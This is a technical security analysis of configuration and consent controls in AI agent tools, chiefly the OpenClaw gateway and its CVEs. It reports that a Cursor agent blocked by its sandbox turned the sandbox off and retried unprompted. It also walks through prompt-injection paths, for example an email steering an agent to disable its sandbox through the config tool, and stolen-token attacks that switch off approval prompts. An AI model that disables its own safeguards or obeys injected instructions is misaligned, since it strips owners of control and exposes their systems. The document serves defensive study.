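A server can also change its tools without anyone editing a settings file. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may declare at the start of a connection that it will send notifications about changes to its tool list. Under the November 2025 specification, a server that has declared this should send a notification when the list changes. The notification doesn't contain the new list or identify what changed. To find out what changed, the client (the agent's software) has to request the list again and compare it with the old one.

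A server might use this feature to offer more tools after the user logs in, or to hide tools that are irrelevant to the current task so that the model has less to read. Kiro supports such changes, and AWS writes in the Kiro changelog that the agent now "refreshes MCP tools dynamically".

The specification requires clients to treat a server's annotations, such as a label that a tool only reads data, as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted. It recommends that clients show users the inputs before calling a tool, ask them to confirm sensitive operations, and always let a person refuse a call. It does not require clients to obtain new consent when a tool appears or its description changes. Notification of these changes is also only recommended, so a client that waits for one may miss them.

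Whether a new tool triggers a prompt therefore depends on the product and its settings. Kiro's rules identify MCP tools by server and tool name, and AWS gives an example that uses a wildcard to allow everything from one server. Under such a rule, a tool that the server adds mid-session would presumably run without a prompt, although it did not exist when the developer wrote the rule.

### Three rules for consent

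When software remembers a developer's approval of a server or tool, the simplest rule is to apply that approval to anything that later appears under the same name. Cursor followed this rule before version 1.3. Automatic approval works the same way in Kiro's MCP guidance, where AWS advises approving only tools that "come from trusted sources with verified code". The advice is sound, but the saved entry is a list of tool names, so it would not show whether the code had changed since someone verified it.

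An approval prompt can name a different file from the one being edited. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants, including Cursor and Claude Code. A project can contain a symbolic link, a file name that leads to a different file elsewhere. In Claude Code, the approval prompt named the harmless link, while the edit went to the file behind it. The model had identified the real target in its reasoning, but the developer never saw that. Anthropic argued that this was not a vulnerability because the developer had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Current versions of Claude Code do warn about such links. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.

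Consent by content ties the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a text and that changes if even one letter does. A local server needs two of them:

h₁ = H(command and its arguments)

h₂ = H(names, descriptions and inputs of all its tools)

The client checks h₁ before starting the program and h₂ before passing the tool list to the model. The checks must be separate because the client has to start a local server before it can read the descriptions. If either value differs from the one the developer approved, the client asks for approval again. This would have caught the replaced command in CVE-2025-54136 and would also catch a rewritten description. The drawback is a prompt for every harmless correction, including a fixed spelling mistake. The client should at least sort the tools before computing h₂, so that the same list in a different order doesn't count as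 a change.

Under the strictest rule, the client asks for approval again at every change, even if the developer has approved the same contents before. Suppose a server offers extra tools while the user is logged in. A developer who approves the first list and then logs in and out ten times causes 20 changes. Consent by name needs one prompt, consent by content needs two (one for each list), and asking every time needs 21. Unlike stored hashes, the extra prompts alert the developer when the server returns to a version that they once approved but that has since turned out to be unsafe.

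| What changes | Consent by name | Consent by content | Consent at each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command behind an approved name | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| The description of an approved tool | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| A return to contents approved earlier | No prompt | No prompt, if the client keeps old hashes | Prompt |
| The server's code, with the same command and descriptions | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |

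A command may run whatever version of a package is newest, and the owner of a remote server can replace its code at any time. Neither change alters the text the client can see, so none of the rules detect it.

The more often an approval prompt appears, the less likely people are to read it. This approval fatigue can make a strict rule less safe in practice than a looser one. Forever Security found flaws in the built-in browsers of five coding tools. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), the company's Gal Weizman said that refusing to trust a project folder makes the tool unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". This is one researcher's impression rather than a measurement, but the incentive he describes is real. In his company's test of Cursor, pressing Enter once approved a command that had come from a web page. When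 the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to.

Consent by content seems the best of the three rules for most developers. The client asks only when there is something new to read, and it can keep the prompt short by showing just the changed lines. Asking every time makes sense for the few servers that can spend money or delete data. Consent by name is defensible only where someone else controls what the name refers to.

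An organisation can take on that job. By default, Kiro users can add any server, but an administrator can turn MCP off or limit it to a vetted list, according to AWS's *MCP* guide for administrators. According to AWS's *MCP Registry Governance, Model Governance, and Document Attachments*, which announced the list with version 0.11, Kiro enforces the versions the administrator has chosen and checks for updates to the list every 24 hours. Developers then see fewer prompts, and a local server can't move to a newer package version until the administrator approves it. This takes up the administrator's time, and developers have to wait for any server or version that is not yet on the list. The protection is weaker for a remote server, because its owner can change the code without changing the address.

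## OpenClaw's gateway: what remote clients could change

Copilot, Amp, Cursor and Kiro took their settings from files, and most of their flaws concerned who could write to those files. OpenClaw has a settings file too, but it also accepts changes over a network connection from an app, a web page or a script. In early 2026, one flaw could give an outsider a credential with full rights over those settings. Several others let clients with limited rights change settings that OpenClaw reserved for administrators.

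### The gateway and its clients

People talk to OpenClaw through messaging apps. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway is a single long-running process that connects it to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other services. Operator clients, such as the Mac app, the command-line tool and a web page called the Control UI, connect to the gateway to manage it. Phones and other computers can also connect as nodes, which give the agent access to functions such as the camera and screen recording.

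By default, the gateway accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. A new device needs approval, called pairing, and then receives a token for later connections. The gateway may approve a direct connection from its own machine automatically, but other connections need explicit approval.

A client's credential carries scopes. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* listed six in July 2026. The read scope covers status, logs and other calls that change nothing. The write scope adds sending messages and invoking tools. The admin scope includes all the others, and a client needs it to change the configuration. The remaining three are for answering approval prompts, pairing devices and reading voice settings that contain secrets. A client with write scope should therefore be able to use the agent but not change how it is set up.

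### How a client changes a setting

OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* recommends this sequence for software that changes settings:

1. The client calls `config.get` and receives the current settings along with their hash.
2. The client sends a change and includes that hash, now called the base hash. `config.patch` changes only the fields it names, while `config.apply` replaces the whole configuration.
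3. The gateway rejects the change if the base hash is out of date, or if the new settings don't fit its schema, which defines the known settings and the values each can take.
4. Otherwise the gateway saves the change and puts it into effect. Its reply to a patch lists which settings changed, but not their values.

Most changes take effect immediately. OpenClaw's *Config hot reload* lists tools, approvals, logging and the gateway's shared password among the settings that need no restart. Other settings, such as the port the gateway listens on, do need one, but by default the gateway restarts itself without waiting for a person.

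OpenClaw has several safeguards on settings changes. Once a settings file exists, the gateway requires a base hash for every patch or replacement. If a patch would remove entries from a list, the client must confirm by naming that exact list in a separate field. OpenClaw's July documentation describes a check that blocks writes that look accidental, such as one that shrinks the file by more than half, unless the request explicitly allows it. Each client can make at most 30 requests in 60 seconds with each method. In July the limit was three.

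### Which mistakes the safeguards catch

Suppose a gateway has approval prompts and the sandbox turned on, and its allowlist names three people who may message the agent. The operator's phone and laptop have both just read the gateway's settings, whose hash is h₀.

| Step | Request | Base hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laptop adds a fourth person to the allowlist | h₀ | Accepted, and the hash becomes h₁ |
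| 2 | The phone sends back its whole copy of the settings with a different model | h₀ | Rejected, because the settings have changed since the phone read them |
| 3 | The phone reads the settings again and repeats the change | h₁ | Accepted, and the hash becomes h₂ |
| 4 | A script that received only part of the allowlist patches it with one name instead of four | h₂ | Rejected, because three names would disappear without confirmation |
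| 5 | Someone with a stolen admin credential turns off approval prompts | h₂ | Accepted, and the hash becomes h₃ |
| 6 | The same person turns off the sandbox | h₃ | Accepted, and the hash becomes h₄ |

Without the hash, step 2 would have erased the person the laptop had just added. Programmers call this a lost update, and requiring a fingerprint of the version being changed is a standard way to prevent it. But a correct hash shows that the sender has seen the latest settings, not that the sender may change them, so the thief in steps 5 and 6 only had to read the current hash before each change.

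The gateway's check on lists requires confirmation only when a client removes an entry. Step 1 added a name to an allowlist, so it needed no confirmation, even though it gave somebody new access. Removing a name from an allowlist usually makes the agent safer. The check does cover removing an entry from a denylist, which is dangerous, but the client supplies the confirmation in the same request, so a thief can provide it as easily as the operator can.

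The other checks don't help either. "Off" is a valid value for an on/off setting, so it passes the schema, and changing one word hardly alters the file's size. Two requests are within both the current limit of 30 a minute and the old limit of three. Even a limit of one a minute would only have delayed the second change by a minute, and a single patch can change several settings anyway.

OpenClaw's *Rate limiting* says the write limit is "not a security boundary", because anyone it applies to already has admin scope. OpenClaw uses it to stop a faulty client or agent from repeating resource-intensive operations in a loop. Raising the limit from three to 30 therefore reduced security very little. All these safeguards are sensible protection against mistakes by people and programs allowed to change the settings, but the gateway relies on the admin scope to stop anyone else from changing them.

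### CVE-2026-25253: a stolen credential with admin scope

At the end of January 2026, OpenClaw fixed a flaw that could give an attacker that scope. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that the Control UI took a gateway address from the link that opened the page, connected to it without asking, and sent the stored token. A malicious link could therefore send the token to an attacker. Restricting the gateway to its own machine did not prevent this, because the victim's browser made the connection.

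The security company depthfirst, which reported the flaw, writes in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) that the stolen token carried both the admin and approvals scopes. Anyone with the token could use the gateway's normal interface to turn off approval prompts and move the agent's commands out of the sandbox, then run commands on the victim's computer without needing a flaw in the sandbox itself.

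The prompts and the sandbox were meant to limit what the agent could do, whoever was instructing it. But anyone with an admin token could switch them off through the same interface used to instruct the agent. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) similarly attributes the gateway's risk to the close coupling of authentication and control over execution, as well as to token theft.

Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by making the Control UI ask before it connects to a new gateway address. The finders also advised users to replace any token that might have leaked. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), describes the automatic connection and the sent token but not the settings that the token could change, so a reader could easily underestimate the flaw.

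The fix closed this way of stealing a token but didn't change what an admin token can do. That is defensible, since operators need some way to administer a gateway remotely. But the Control UI, which people use mostly for chatting, doesn't need admin scope all the time. It can now run with limited access, and a user who needs more can request admin scope, which someone with that authority must approve.

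Removing only the admin scope would not have been enough in January, because a thief with the approvals scope could have left the prompts on and answered them. The sandbox would still have limited the commands if the operator had turned it on.

### Write scope that reached admin settings

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 OpenClaw security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. The gateway's network interface accounts for 121 of them, more than any other part. Of those 121, seven are rated critical and 47 high. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) uses a different set of reports and assigns 35.3% of the weaknesses to access, the largest category. That category also includes agents acting beyond their permissions, so the figure doesn't measure the gateway alone.

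In one group of advisories, a client with write scope could not call `config.patch` but could change a stored setting by another route. The first, GHSA-hfpr-jhpq-x4rm (reproduced in PT Security's *PT-2026-26501*, 2026), involved `chat.send`, which delivers a message to the agent. OpenClaw treats some messages that begin with a slash as commands, and `/config set` changes a setting. The gateway marked every command sent through `chat.send` as authorised, and the code behind `/config` didn't check the client's scope. Since version 2026.3.7, changing a setting this way has required admin scope, but a client with write scope can still read settings with `/config show`.

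The next route was the `/allowlist` command, which controls who may message the agent. *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9*, an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, covers this flaw, also known as CVE-2026-35621. OpenClaw had already added admin checks to `/config` and `/plugins` but had missed `/allowlist`. The gateway refused a `config.patch` from a client with write scope for lacking admin scope, but the same client could then add a stranger to the list by sending an `/allowlist` command as a chat message. In the text GitLab publishes, the person who reported the flaw also noted that an earlier advisory had described the same kind of gap in another command, `/acp`.

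More routes turned up over the next two months:

| Flaw | Route open to a client with write scope | What the client could change | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-hfpr-jhpq-x4rm | `/config` through `chat.send` | Stored settings | 2026.3.7 |
| CVE-2026-35621 | `/allowlist` through `chat.send` | Who may message the agent | 2026.3.24 |
| GHSA-3q42-xmxv-9vfr | `chat.send` | Stored voice settings | 2026.3.28 |
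| CVE-2026-41359 | The `send` endpoint | Telegram settings and scheduled jobs | 2026.3.28 |
| CVE-2026-43568 | `/dreaming` | Whether a memory feature is on | 2026.4.10 |
| CVE-2026-42433 | Message tools | The stored profile for Matrix, a chat service | 2026.4.10 |
| CVE-2026-53847 | A command of the Active Memory feature | Global configuration | 2026.5.6 |

Some of these settings matter much more than others. Changing the voice is a nuisance, but adding an entry to the allowlist lets a stranger give the agent instructions. A scheduled job can start the agent long after the client that created it has disconnected.

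The Active Memory flaw is the hardest to judge. According to the advisory in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a caller with write scope could change global configuration, and the practical impact depends on how the operator has set up the gateway. The advisory doesn't list the affected settings. VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVE numbers, scored the flaw 5.3, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53847* (2026).

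### Why closing one route left others open

For a scope *s*, let M(*s*) be the methods that a client with that scope may call, and let W(*m*) be the settings that a call to method *m* can end up changing. The client can then change

⋃ W(*m*), over every *m* in M(*s*).

Reserving `config.patch` for administrators removes one method from M(write) but doesn't change W(`chat.send`), which contains every setting that any chat command can change. If ten commands can each change a setting and only nine check permissions, a client can still use the tenth to change its setting.

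OpenClaw mostly added the checks one command at a time, so developers could forget one whenever they added a feature. They had already written several checks for this problem when the `/dreaming` command shipped without one. OSV's *GHSA-5gjc-grvm-m88j* (2026) lists 2026.4.5 as the first affected version, about four weeks after the `/config` fix.

It would be safer to check each setting at the point where the gateway saves it, because every route passes through there. This is field-level access control, and it needs one rule for each setting instead of one for each combination of setting and route. A slight difficulty is that the code that saves the file needs information about who requested the change. In the `/allowlist` case, the gateway did pass the client's scopes along with the message, but the code that handled the command checked only a general flag showing that the sender could use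 commands.

Some legitimate requests have no gateway scopes. An authorised person can send `/config` from a messaging app, where OpenClaw applies different rules. The fix in 2026.3.7 left this unchanged by design, so the new admin checks applied only to messages from gateway clients and depended on the gateway recognising where a message came from.

That recognition could fail too. GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) describes a client with limited scopes sending a command into a conversation that also had a delivery route to an outside messaging app. The gateway treated the command as if it had come from that app, and so could skip the admin and approvals checks, although the request still carried the client's lower scopes. OffSeq's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* lists 2026.5.18 as the fixed version. Enforcing a request's limited scopes regardless of where it seemed to come from would probably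 have prevented this.

### The current scope rules

Before running each request, OpenClaw's gateway now works out the required scope from the request's contents as well as the method's name. For example, the `agent` method needs write scope for an ordinary message but admin scope for one that resets the conversation. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* says the gateway refuses any method that has no assigned scope. Write scope is enough to call `tools.invoke`, but OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol operator methods* says that only administrators can use some of the tools it can run, including those for scheduled jobs and the gateway itself.

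The number of scopes has also grown from six to ten. In the current version of OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, a client can be allowed to continue its owner's conversations without being able to invoke tools across the whole gateway.

The rules for changing a conversation's settings come closest to field-level access control. A client can choose the model or the level of effort for its owner's conversations without admin scope. It needs admin scope to change the sandbox, choose the full permission mode, or set any field that the gateway doesn't recognise. If a developer adds a field and forgets to classify it, only clients with admin scope can change it, which is much safer than opening it to everyone.

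Chat commands have less of this protection. `/config set` and `/config unset` need admin scope, but the command's handler checks for it after `chat.send` has accepted the message. Refusing unclassified methods doesn't help with a new chat command, since `chat.send` is already classified, so whoever writes the command presumably still has to remember to add the check. `config.patch` also still doesn't distinguish between settings, so a client that needs to change one harmless setting through it must have a scope that also covers the approval rules.

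Operators with several users can assign each person a role that limits their scopes. A client gets only the scopes that its connection was granted and the role also allows. A credential with write scope can therefore only read under a read-only role, and a broad role adds nothing to a credential with narrower scopes. The role also limits the effect of pairing mistakes, because approving a device cannot give its owner more than the role allows.

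Gateways that use one shared password or token are an exception. Some of their web interfaces give anyone who presents that secret the full default set of operator scopes, even if the client asked for fewer. OpenClaw documents this as intended and therefore left these interfaces out of the route-inheritance advisory. If an operator gives a "read-only" script the shared secret, these interfaces won't limit it to read-only access.

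OpenClaw's scopes are intended as guardrails among people who already trust one another. For people who don't, the project recommends separate gateways, run under separate system accounts or on separate machines. This separation protects better than any scope check, but it doesn't address the theft of a trusted person's credential. In that case, a narrow scope can still limit the damage.

### A score of 2.3 or 7.1

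How serious these flaws were is a matter of dispute, most visibly for CVE-2026-41359, which let a client with write scope change Telegram settings and scheduled jobs. GitHub's advisory has a score of 2.3, as OSV's *GHSA-767m-xrhc-fxm7* (2026) shows. VulnCheck's score, in OSV's *CVE-2026-41359* (2026), is 7.1. Both used version 4.0 of CVSS and agreed that an attacker could work over a network, needed only low privileges and did not need anyone else to act. They disagreed on three items:

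| Item | GitHub's advisory | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Special conditions that must hold before an attack works | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | Low |
| Loss of integrity (unauthorised changes) | Low | High |
| Score | 2.3 | 7.1 |

The disagreement about confidentiality did not change the score, so the gap comes from the other two items. VulnCheck's entry for the `/allowlist` flaw, in OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), assumes no loss of confidentiality but is otherwise identical, and it also scores 7.1.

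OpenClaw's maintainers accepted that the flaw was real and had shipped to users. They argued that "high is too high given the narrower scope", because an attacker needed a working credential and could reach only particular settings. They called the severity medium, although the flaw's CVSS score of 2.3 is classed as low. They gave similar reasons for their rating of the `/config` flaw, which scored 4.3. The attacker needed write scope, access to `chat.send` and a gateway with the `/config` command enabled, so not just anyone on the internet could exploit it.

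OpenClaw's trust model supports this reading, since it treats every authenticated operator of a gateway as trusted. A client with write scope can already send the agent messages and invoke many of its tools. If all the clients are one person's own devices, the flaw only gives that person another way to do what they could already do. In its advisories, OpenClaw treats changes made by the model itself differently, because it recognises a boundary between the model and the operator.

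The lower score, however, seems to understate the effect on integrity. Telegram settings and scheduled jobs affect what the agent does later and on whose behalf, so the damage can go well beyond the one value that changed. The argument about trusted operators is also too broad. If a client with write scope deserved the same trust as an administrator, there would be no reason to reserve `config.patch` for administrators, and nothing to fix. The maintainers' point about special conditions is stronger, since a gateway that doesn't use Telegram presumably has fewer settings at risk. Medium is a fair rating for a single owner with no limited clients, but VulnCheck's 7.1 is closer for a team that gives guests or scripts only write scope to keep them from changing the settings.

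Two sets of scores exist partly because the maintainers and VulnCheck wanted different things. The security company Socket reports that VulnCheck tried to claim a large batch of OpenClaw advisories for evaluation, including 170 that had no CVE number. One maintainer did not answer an enquiry, and another replied that GitHub's advisories were "fine at this stage". MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, objected to VulnCheck's use of the claiming procedure.

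Version 2026.3.28 fixed the flaw before either score was published, so anyone who updated promptly didn't need to choose between them. But many organisations use severity to decide what to update first. One that deals only with flaws scored 7.0 or higher would have acted if it relied on VulnCheck's score, but not if it relied on GitHub's.

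## OpenClaw's own agent: from a forbidden list to no write access

Scopes control which remote clients can change OpenClaw's settings. In early 2026, OpenClaw's own agent could also change them, using a built-in tool called `gateway` that sent the same `config.patch` and `config.apply` requests as an administrator's app. OpenClaw tightened the limits on this tool twice in April and had removed the tool's ability to write settings by September. The agent can still change its settings indirectly by sending a request to another part of OpenClaw, often without a person's approval.

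### Why the agent had the tool

People usually talk to OpenClaw in a messaging app, which has no settings page for it. An owner who wants a different model, or wants the assistant to stay quiet in a group chat until someone mentions it, will naturally ask the assistant. Without a tool for changing settings, the assistant could only explain which file to edit or command to type. OpenClaw still offers this kind of convenience, and says that a user can ask an agent on Telegram to install a plugin without opening a terminal.

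OpenClaw made the tool available only in the owner's conversations, so a stranger in a group chat couldn't ask the assistant to reconfigure itself. This didn't stop prompt injection, because the owner's words are not the only ones that reach the model. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to change a setting:

1. The owner sends the request, so the `gateway` tool is available.
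2. The agent fetches the email, and its text joins the owner's message in the model's input.
3. The model follows the instruction in the email and calls the `gateway` tool.
4. OpenClaw checks whose conversation this is. It is the owner's, so the call passes.

OpenClaw identified the owner correctly, but whoever wrote the email chose the change. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes the same limit in another feature, which permits tools according to who sent the message but "does not authenticate other content in the model prompt". OpenClaw therefore also needed a check on the change itself.

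### Two fixes in April

That check was a denylist. According to the security company Miggo, OpenClaw compared each change the agent requested with a list of protected settings and refused any that would alter one of them. It allowed all other changes.

OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) describes the settings missing from the list in CVE-2026-45001. The agent could change the sandbox, switch plugins on or off, and alter the gateway's authentication and encryption. It could also change the MCP servers, the routing of hooks (automatic triggers), and the rules that keep it away from internal network addresses and certain files. An agent that followed injected text could make any of these changes permanently. Version 2026.4.20 added the missing settings to the guard.

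That version also fixed a problem that no list of names would have solved, which was that the guard did not cover overrides for particular agents or changes to single entries inside a list of items. OpenClaw can store one setting in several places, because an operator can set a default for all agents and then override it for one of them. Protecting the default sandbox setting therefore achieves little if the agent can override it for itself.

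Three days later, judging by the version numbers, OpenClaw replaced the denylist with an allowlist in version 2026.4.23. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-45006, explains that the developers had maintained the denylist by hand and that it had not kept up with the settings. Under the denylist, the agent could still change settings that affected how commands ran, where network traffic went and which credentials OpenClaw forwarded. The allowlist covered a few prompt and model settings, plus the ones that control whether the agent answers only when someone mentions it. OpenClaw rejected any other change before the request reached the gateway.

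The difference between the two flaws' severity scores is hard to justify. VulnCheck gave CVE-2026-45001 a 6.0 and CVE-2026-45006 a 7.7, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) and *CVE-2026-45006* (2026). It assumed the same kind of attacker and the same loss of integrity for both, but scored CVE-2026-45001 lower because it assumed that flaw exposed little data and could not interrupt the service. However, CVE-2026-45001 let the agent change the MCP servers, and adding a local server normally means running a program chosen by whoever adds it. The flaw could therefore probably do as much harm as CVE-2026-45006.

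OpenClaw's maintainers also rated the flaws differently. They rated CVE-2026-45001 medium, noting that it did not let an outsider break into the gateway directly. The tool in CVE-2026-45006 was available only in the owner's conversations, but they kept that flaw at high because the AI model is "not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security model, a reason that applies equally to CVE-2026-45001.

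### What each kind of list leaves open

An invented example shows why the type of list matters. A program has 200 settings, including 40 sensitive ones that are all on a denylist. Its developers later add 30 settings, 10 of them sensitive, but don't update the list. The table compares this denylist with two allowlists that also aren't updated. One names all 160 of the original harmless settings, and the other names only eight of them.

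| List | Settings the agent can change at first | After 30 new settings | Sensitive settings left open | Harmless settings blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist of 40 | 160 | 190 | 10 | 0 |
| Allowlist of 160 | 160 | 160 | 0 | 20 |
| Allowlist of 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 172 |

At first, the denylist and the longer allowlist permit the same changes. They differ only when the developers forget a setting, which the agent can then change under the denylist but not under the allowlist. More careful developers would leave fewer gaps in the denylist, but if they remembered nine of the ten new sensitive settings, the agent could still change the tenth, and that may be all an attacker needs.

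People also notice a missing entry sooner in an allowlist than in a denylist. The owner finds out that an allowlist omits a harmless setting as soon as the assistant refuses a request, but a denylist that omits a sensitive setting appears to work until somebody looks for the gap.

Per-agent overrides leave more gaps in the denylist. Suppose an operator has three agents, and 12 of the original 40 sensitive settings can also be set separately for each one. Those settings can then be changed in 36 more places. A denylist that names only the defaults leaves all 36 open, even if the developers never add another setting. An allowlist blocks them without anyone having to anticipate them, unless its patterns are broad enough to match them.

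OpenClaw's choice resembles the short allowlist in the table. OpenClaw blocked many harmless changes to avoid judging hundreds of settings one at a time. The developers of Rails, a framework for building websites, had moved from a denylist to an allowlist years earlier, for reasons covered in a later section.

### Was it safe to let the agent change its own prompt?

OpenClaw's allowlist left a risk because it included settings for the prompt. Like an edited instruction file, a changed prompt can steer every later conversation without adding any permissions. For example, an agent already allowed to read invoices and send messages might start sending a copy of every invoice to an outsider.

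The model settings carry a smaller risk. GitHub's researcher found that some models were harder to mislead than others, so an attacker could first make the agent switch to one that is easier to mislead. The switch adds no permissions, but it makes the next injection more likely to work.

The mention settings affect how much text from strangers the model acts on. OpenClaw counts them among the controls on where the assistant may act. If an injection turns off the mention requirement, the agent may start responding to every message in a group, including those from people who want to misuse it.

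The allowlist was still much safer than the denylist it replaced. None of these settings directly lets the agent run a new program or leave its sandbox, whereas several of the omitted settings did. But a persistent change to the prompt is useful to an attacker, so it should have required the owner's approval. OpenClaw could also have let the agent change its prompt for the current conversation only, which would be enough for many ordinary requests, such as "answer more briefly".

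By August 2026, OpenClaw had become stricter about changes to the default model. According to OpenClaw, the setup agent could not edit it as an ordinary setting. The agent had to use a dedicated operation that tested the new model first, and a person had to approve the change. OpenClaw seems to have worried less about injection than about the setup agent cutting off its own access to a working model.

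### An agent with a shell doesn't need the tool

The strongest objection to the April fixes is that many OpenClaw agents could change their settings without the `gateway` tool. The settings are in `openclaw.json` in the owner's home folder. By default, the agent can run commands on the same computer without approval prompts, which OpenClaw describes as intentional. An agent that can run any command as the owner can also edit `openclaw.json`. In the earlier notation, T(P₀) is the same in a default installation whether the tool has a denylist, an allowlist or no guard.

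OpenClaw's rule is that anyone who can modify the configuration is a trusted operator. In a default installation, this rule therefore covers the model, even though the model is not trusted under the advisory.

The two statements have different purposes, which partly resolves the conflict. OpenClaw uses the rule about the file to sort vulnerability reports. If a report assumes that the attacker can already edit the settings, the attacker has little left to gain. The other statement is about how much authority OpenClaw should give the model. It is consistent to say that a model shouldn't have an operator's power and that anyone who can edit the file has that power. The problem is that OpenClaw gives the model that power by default.

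OpenClaw counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the attack also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. An injected agent that turned off the sandbox through the `gateway` tool got past a guard, so OpenClaw published an advisory. If the same agent edited the file from an unrestricted shell, the owner would also lose the sandbox, but oddly, the rule wouldn't count this as a vulnerability because there would be no guard to get past.

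How much the guard was worth therefore depended on what else the agent could do:

| How the agent runs commands | Another way to change settings | What a guard on the tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| On the owner's computer, without approval (the default) | Editing the file | Little against an attacker, though it prevents some mistakes |
| On the owner's computer, with approval for each command | Editing the file with a command that a person approves | A lot, because the unguarded tool needed no approval |
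| Inside a sandbox | None, if the settings file is outside the sandbox | It protects the sandbox, if the agent can use the tool there |
| Not at all | None, if the agent has no file tools either | It is the main protection for the settings |

Even in a default installation, the guard probably reduced the number of accidents and crude attacks. A model trying to solve a problem is more likely to change a setting if it has a tool for that purpose, and a refusal may prompt it to ask the owner. An attacker's text also has to get the model to look for a file instead of making one obvious tool call. A capable model can still overcome these obstacles easily.

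The approval row depends on the agent's file tools as well as its shell, because an agent that needs consent to run commands might still be able to write directly to the settings file. OpenClaw can confine file tools to the agent's own workspace, but its *Tool and agent permissions* lists this as optional, so the operator has to turn it on.

The guard mattered most to operators who sandboxed their agents, because those without a sandbox had much less to lose from the flaw. OpenClaw's sandbox normally keeps the agent from reaching the settings file, or even its own workspace, on the host. The `gateway` tool, however, changes the host's configuration. Before version 2026.4.20, if a sandboxed session's own tool rules allowed `gateway`, a prompt-injected agent could have used it to turn off the sandbox.

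A sandbox protects the settings only if the operator doesn't open a path to them. Operators can share extra folders with the sandbox, but OpenClaw refuses a list of dangerous ones, including system folders and several that hold credentials. The published list doesn't name `~/.openclaw`, where the settings are, so operators should avoid sharing that folder. OpenClaw also has an "elevated" option that runs commands outside the sandbox, and the project advises operators to permit this for very few people.

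### The tool lost its write access, but the agent kept a way to change settings

By September 2026, the `gateway` tool could read the configuration and start an update at the owner's request, but it could no longer change settings. OpenClaw still restricted the tool to the owner because the configuration can reveal secrets and details of the owner's computers, and because an update changes the installed software. *Tool and agent permissions* doesn't explain why OpenClaw removed write access. The most likely reason is that OpenClaw had built another way to make changes.

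The agent now requests changes through a different tool, `openclaw`. The tool passes each request to a separate setup agent, which can act only through a fixed set of operations, such as installing a plugin or changing one setting. Ordinary software then checks whether the operation needs a person's approval. The setup agent is also a language model, so injected text might mislead it, but it cannot approve its own proposals.

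In August, OpenClaw required a person to approve every change that an ordinary agent requested in this way. The setup agent could propose changes to nearly any setting, except for a short list that included credentials and model providers. This was another denylist, but much less dangerous than the one OpenClaw had abandoned in April, because if the developers left something off it, the owner would still see an approval prompt before anything changed.

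OpenClaw had relaxed this requirement by September. Sessions with "Full Access" no longer needed approval for permitted changes, even if they had that access only by default. According to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, an operator with the admin scope can select Full Access for a session, and if nobody selects a mode, OpenClaw infers Full Access when the agent can already run commands on the gateway's computer without restriction. A default installation appears to qualify. Agents with less access still need a person's approval for each change, unless the operator has given them standing permission.

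The inferred version makes sense when an agent can already edit the settings file, because asking for approval in the `openclaw` tool then doesn't reduce T(P₀) and trains the owner to press "allow". But an operator can also select Full Access while denying the agent its shell and file tools. OpenClaw warns that the agent can then still obtain changes that let code run on the host, such as a new plugin. In that case the `openclaw` tool increases the agent's real authority, since the agent couldn't have edited the file without it.

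Operators can require approval everywhere by setting `autoApproveChanges` to false. The agent can't reverse this through the `openclaw` tool without a person's approval, and it can't give itself standing permission. Like Zhang and Zhang's ceiling, the setting works only if the agent can't edit it. An agent with an unrestricted shell may be able to change it in the settings file, so it protects reliably only when combined with a sandbox or controls on commands and file edits.

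Removing write access therefore protected default installations less than it appears to. An injected agent could no longer change settings with the `gateway` tool, but it could request many of the same changes through the `openclaw` tool, and OpenClaw would apply them without anyone's approval. Owners who had restricted their agents gained more, because each request now triggered an approval prompt instead of relying on a list of forbidden settings.

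### What owners lost in convenience

The April allowlist made the assistant less useful for setup. Owners could no longer ask it to add an MCP server or enable a plugin through the `gateway` tool, and had to make the change in an app, a web page or a terminal. The August design let them ask again, but they had to approve the change in OpenClaw's own interface. Answering "yes" in Telegram had no effect, which was inconvenient for people who had chosen OpenClaw to manage everything from a chat.

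OpenClaw has since moved approvals into the chat where the owner made the request. Some messaging apps show "Allow once" and "Deny" buttons, and in others the owner types a command with the request number. An approval covers only the exact change shown, and a request expires after ten minutes. OpenClaw still doesn't accept a plain "yes", presumably because the owner could be answering something else in the conversation. This seems a good compromise for a restricted agent, since the owner can change a setting from a phone with one extra tap.

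Some inconvenience remains. Every delegated request takes longer because it involves a second model, and an owner can't start an interactive setup wizard from such a chat. Owners who choose one of the limited tool profiles have to add the `openclaw` tool themselves. In those profiles, the `gateway` tool is now only for maintenance, such as updates and restarts, and can't read the configuration unless the owner allows it.

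A limited profile may not be enough if the owner runs several agents. The messaging profile has no shell or file tools, but by default OpenClaw lets an agent with that profile message other agents on the same gateway. A prompt-injected agent that can't change a setting might get a more powerful agent to change it. This is the same weakness that let Copilot change Claude Code's settings, except that the agent sends a message instead of editing a file. Operators can restrict which agents may contact each other or put them on separate gateways.

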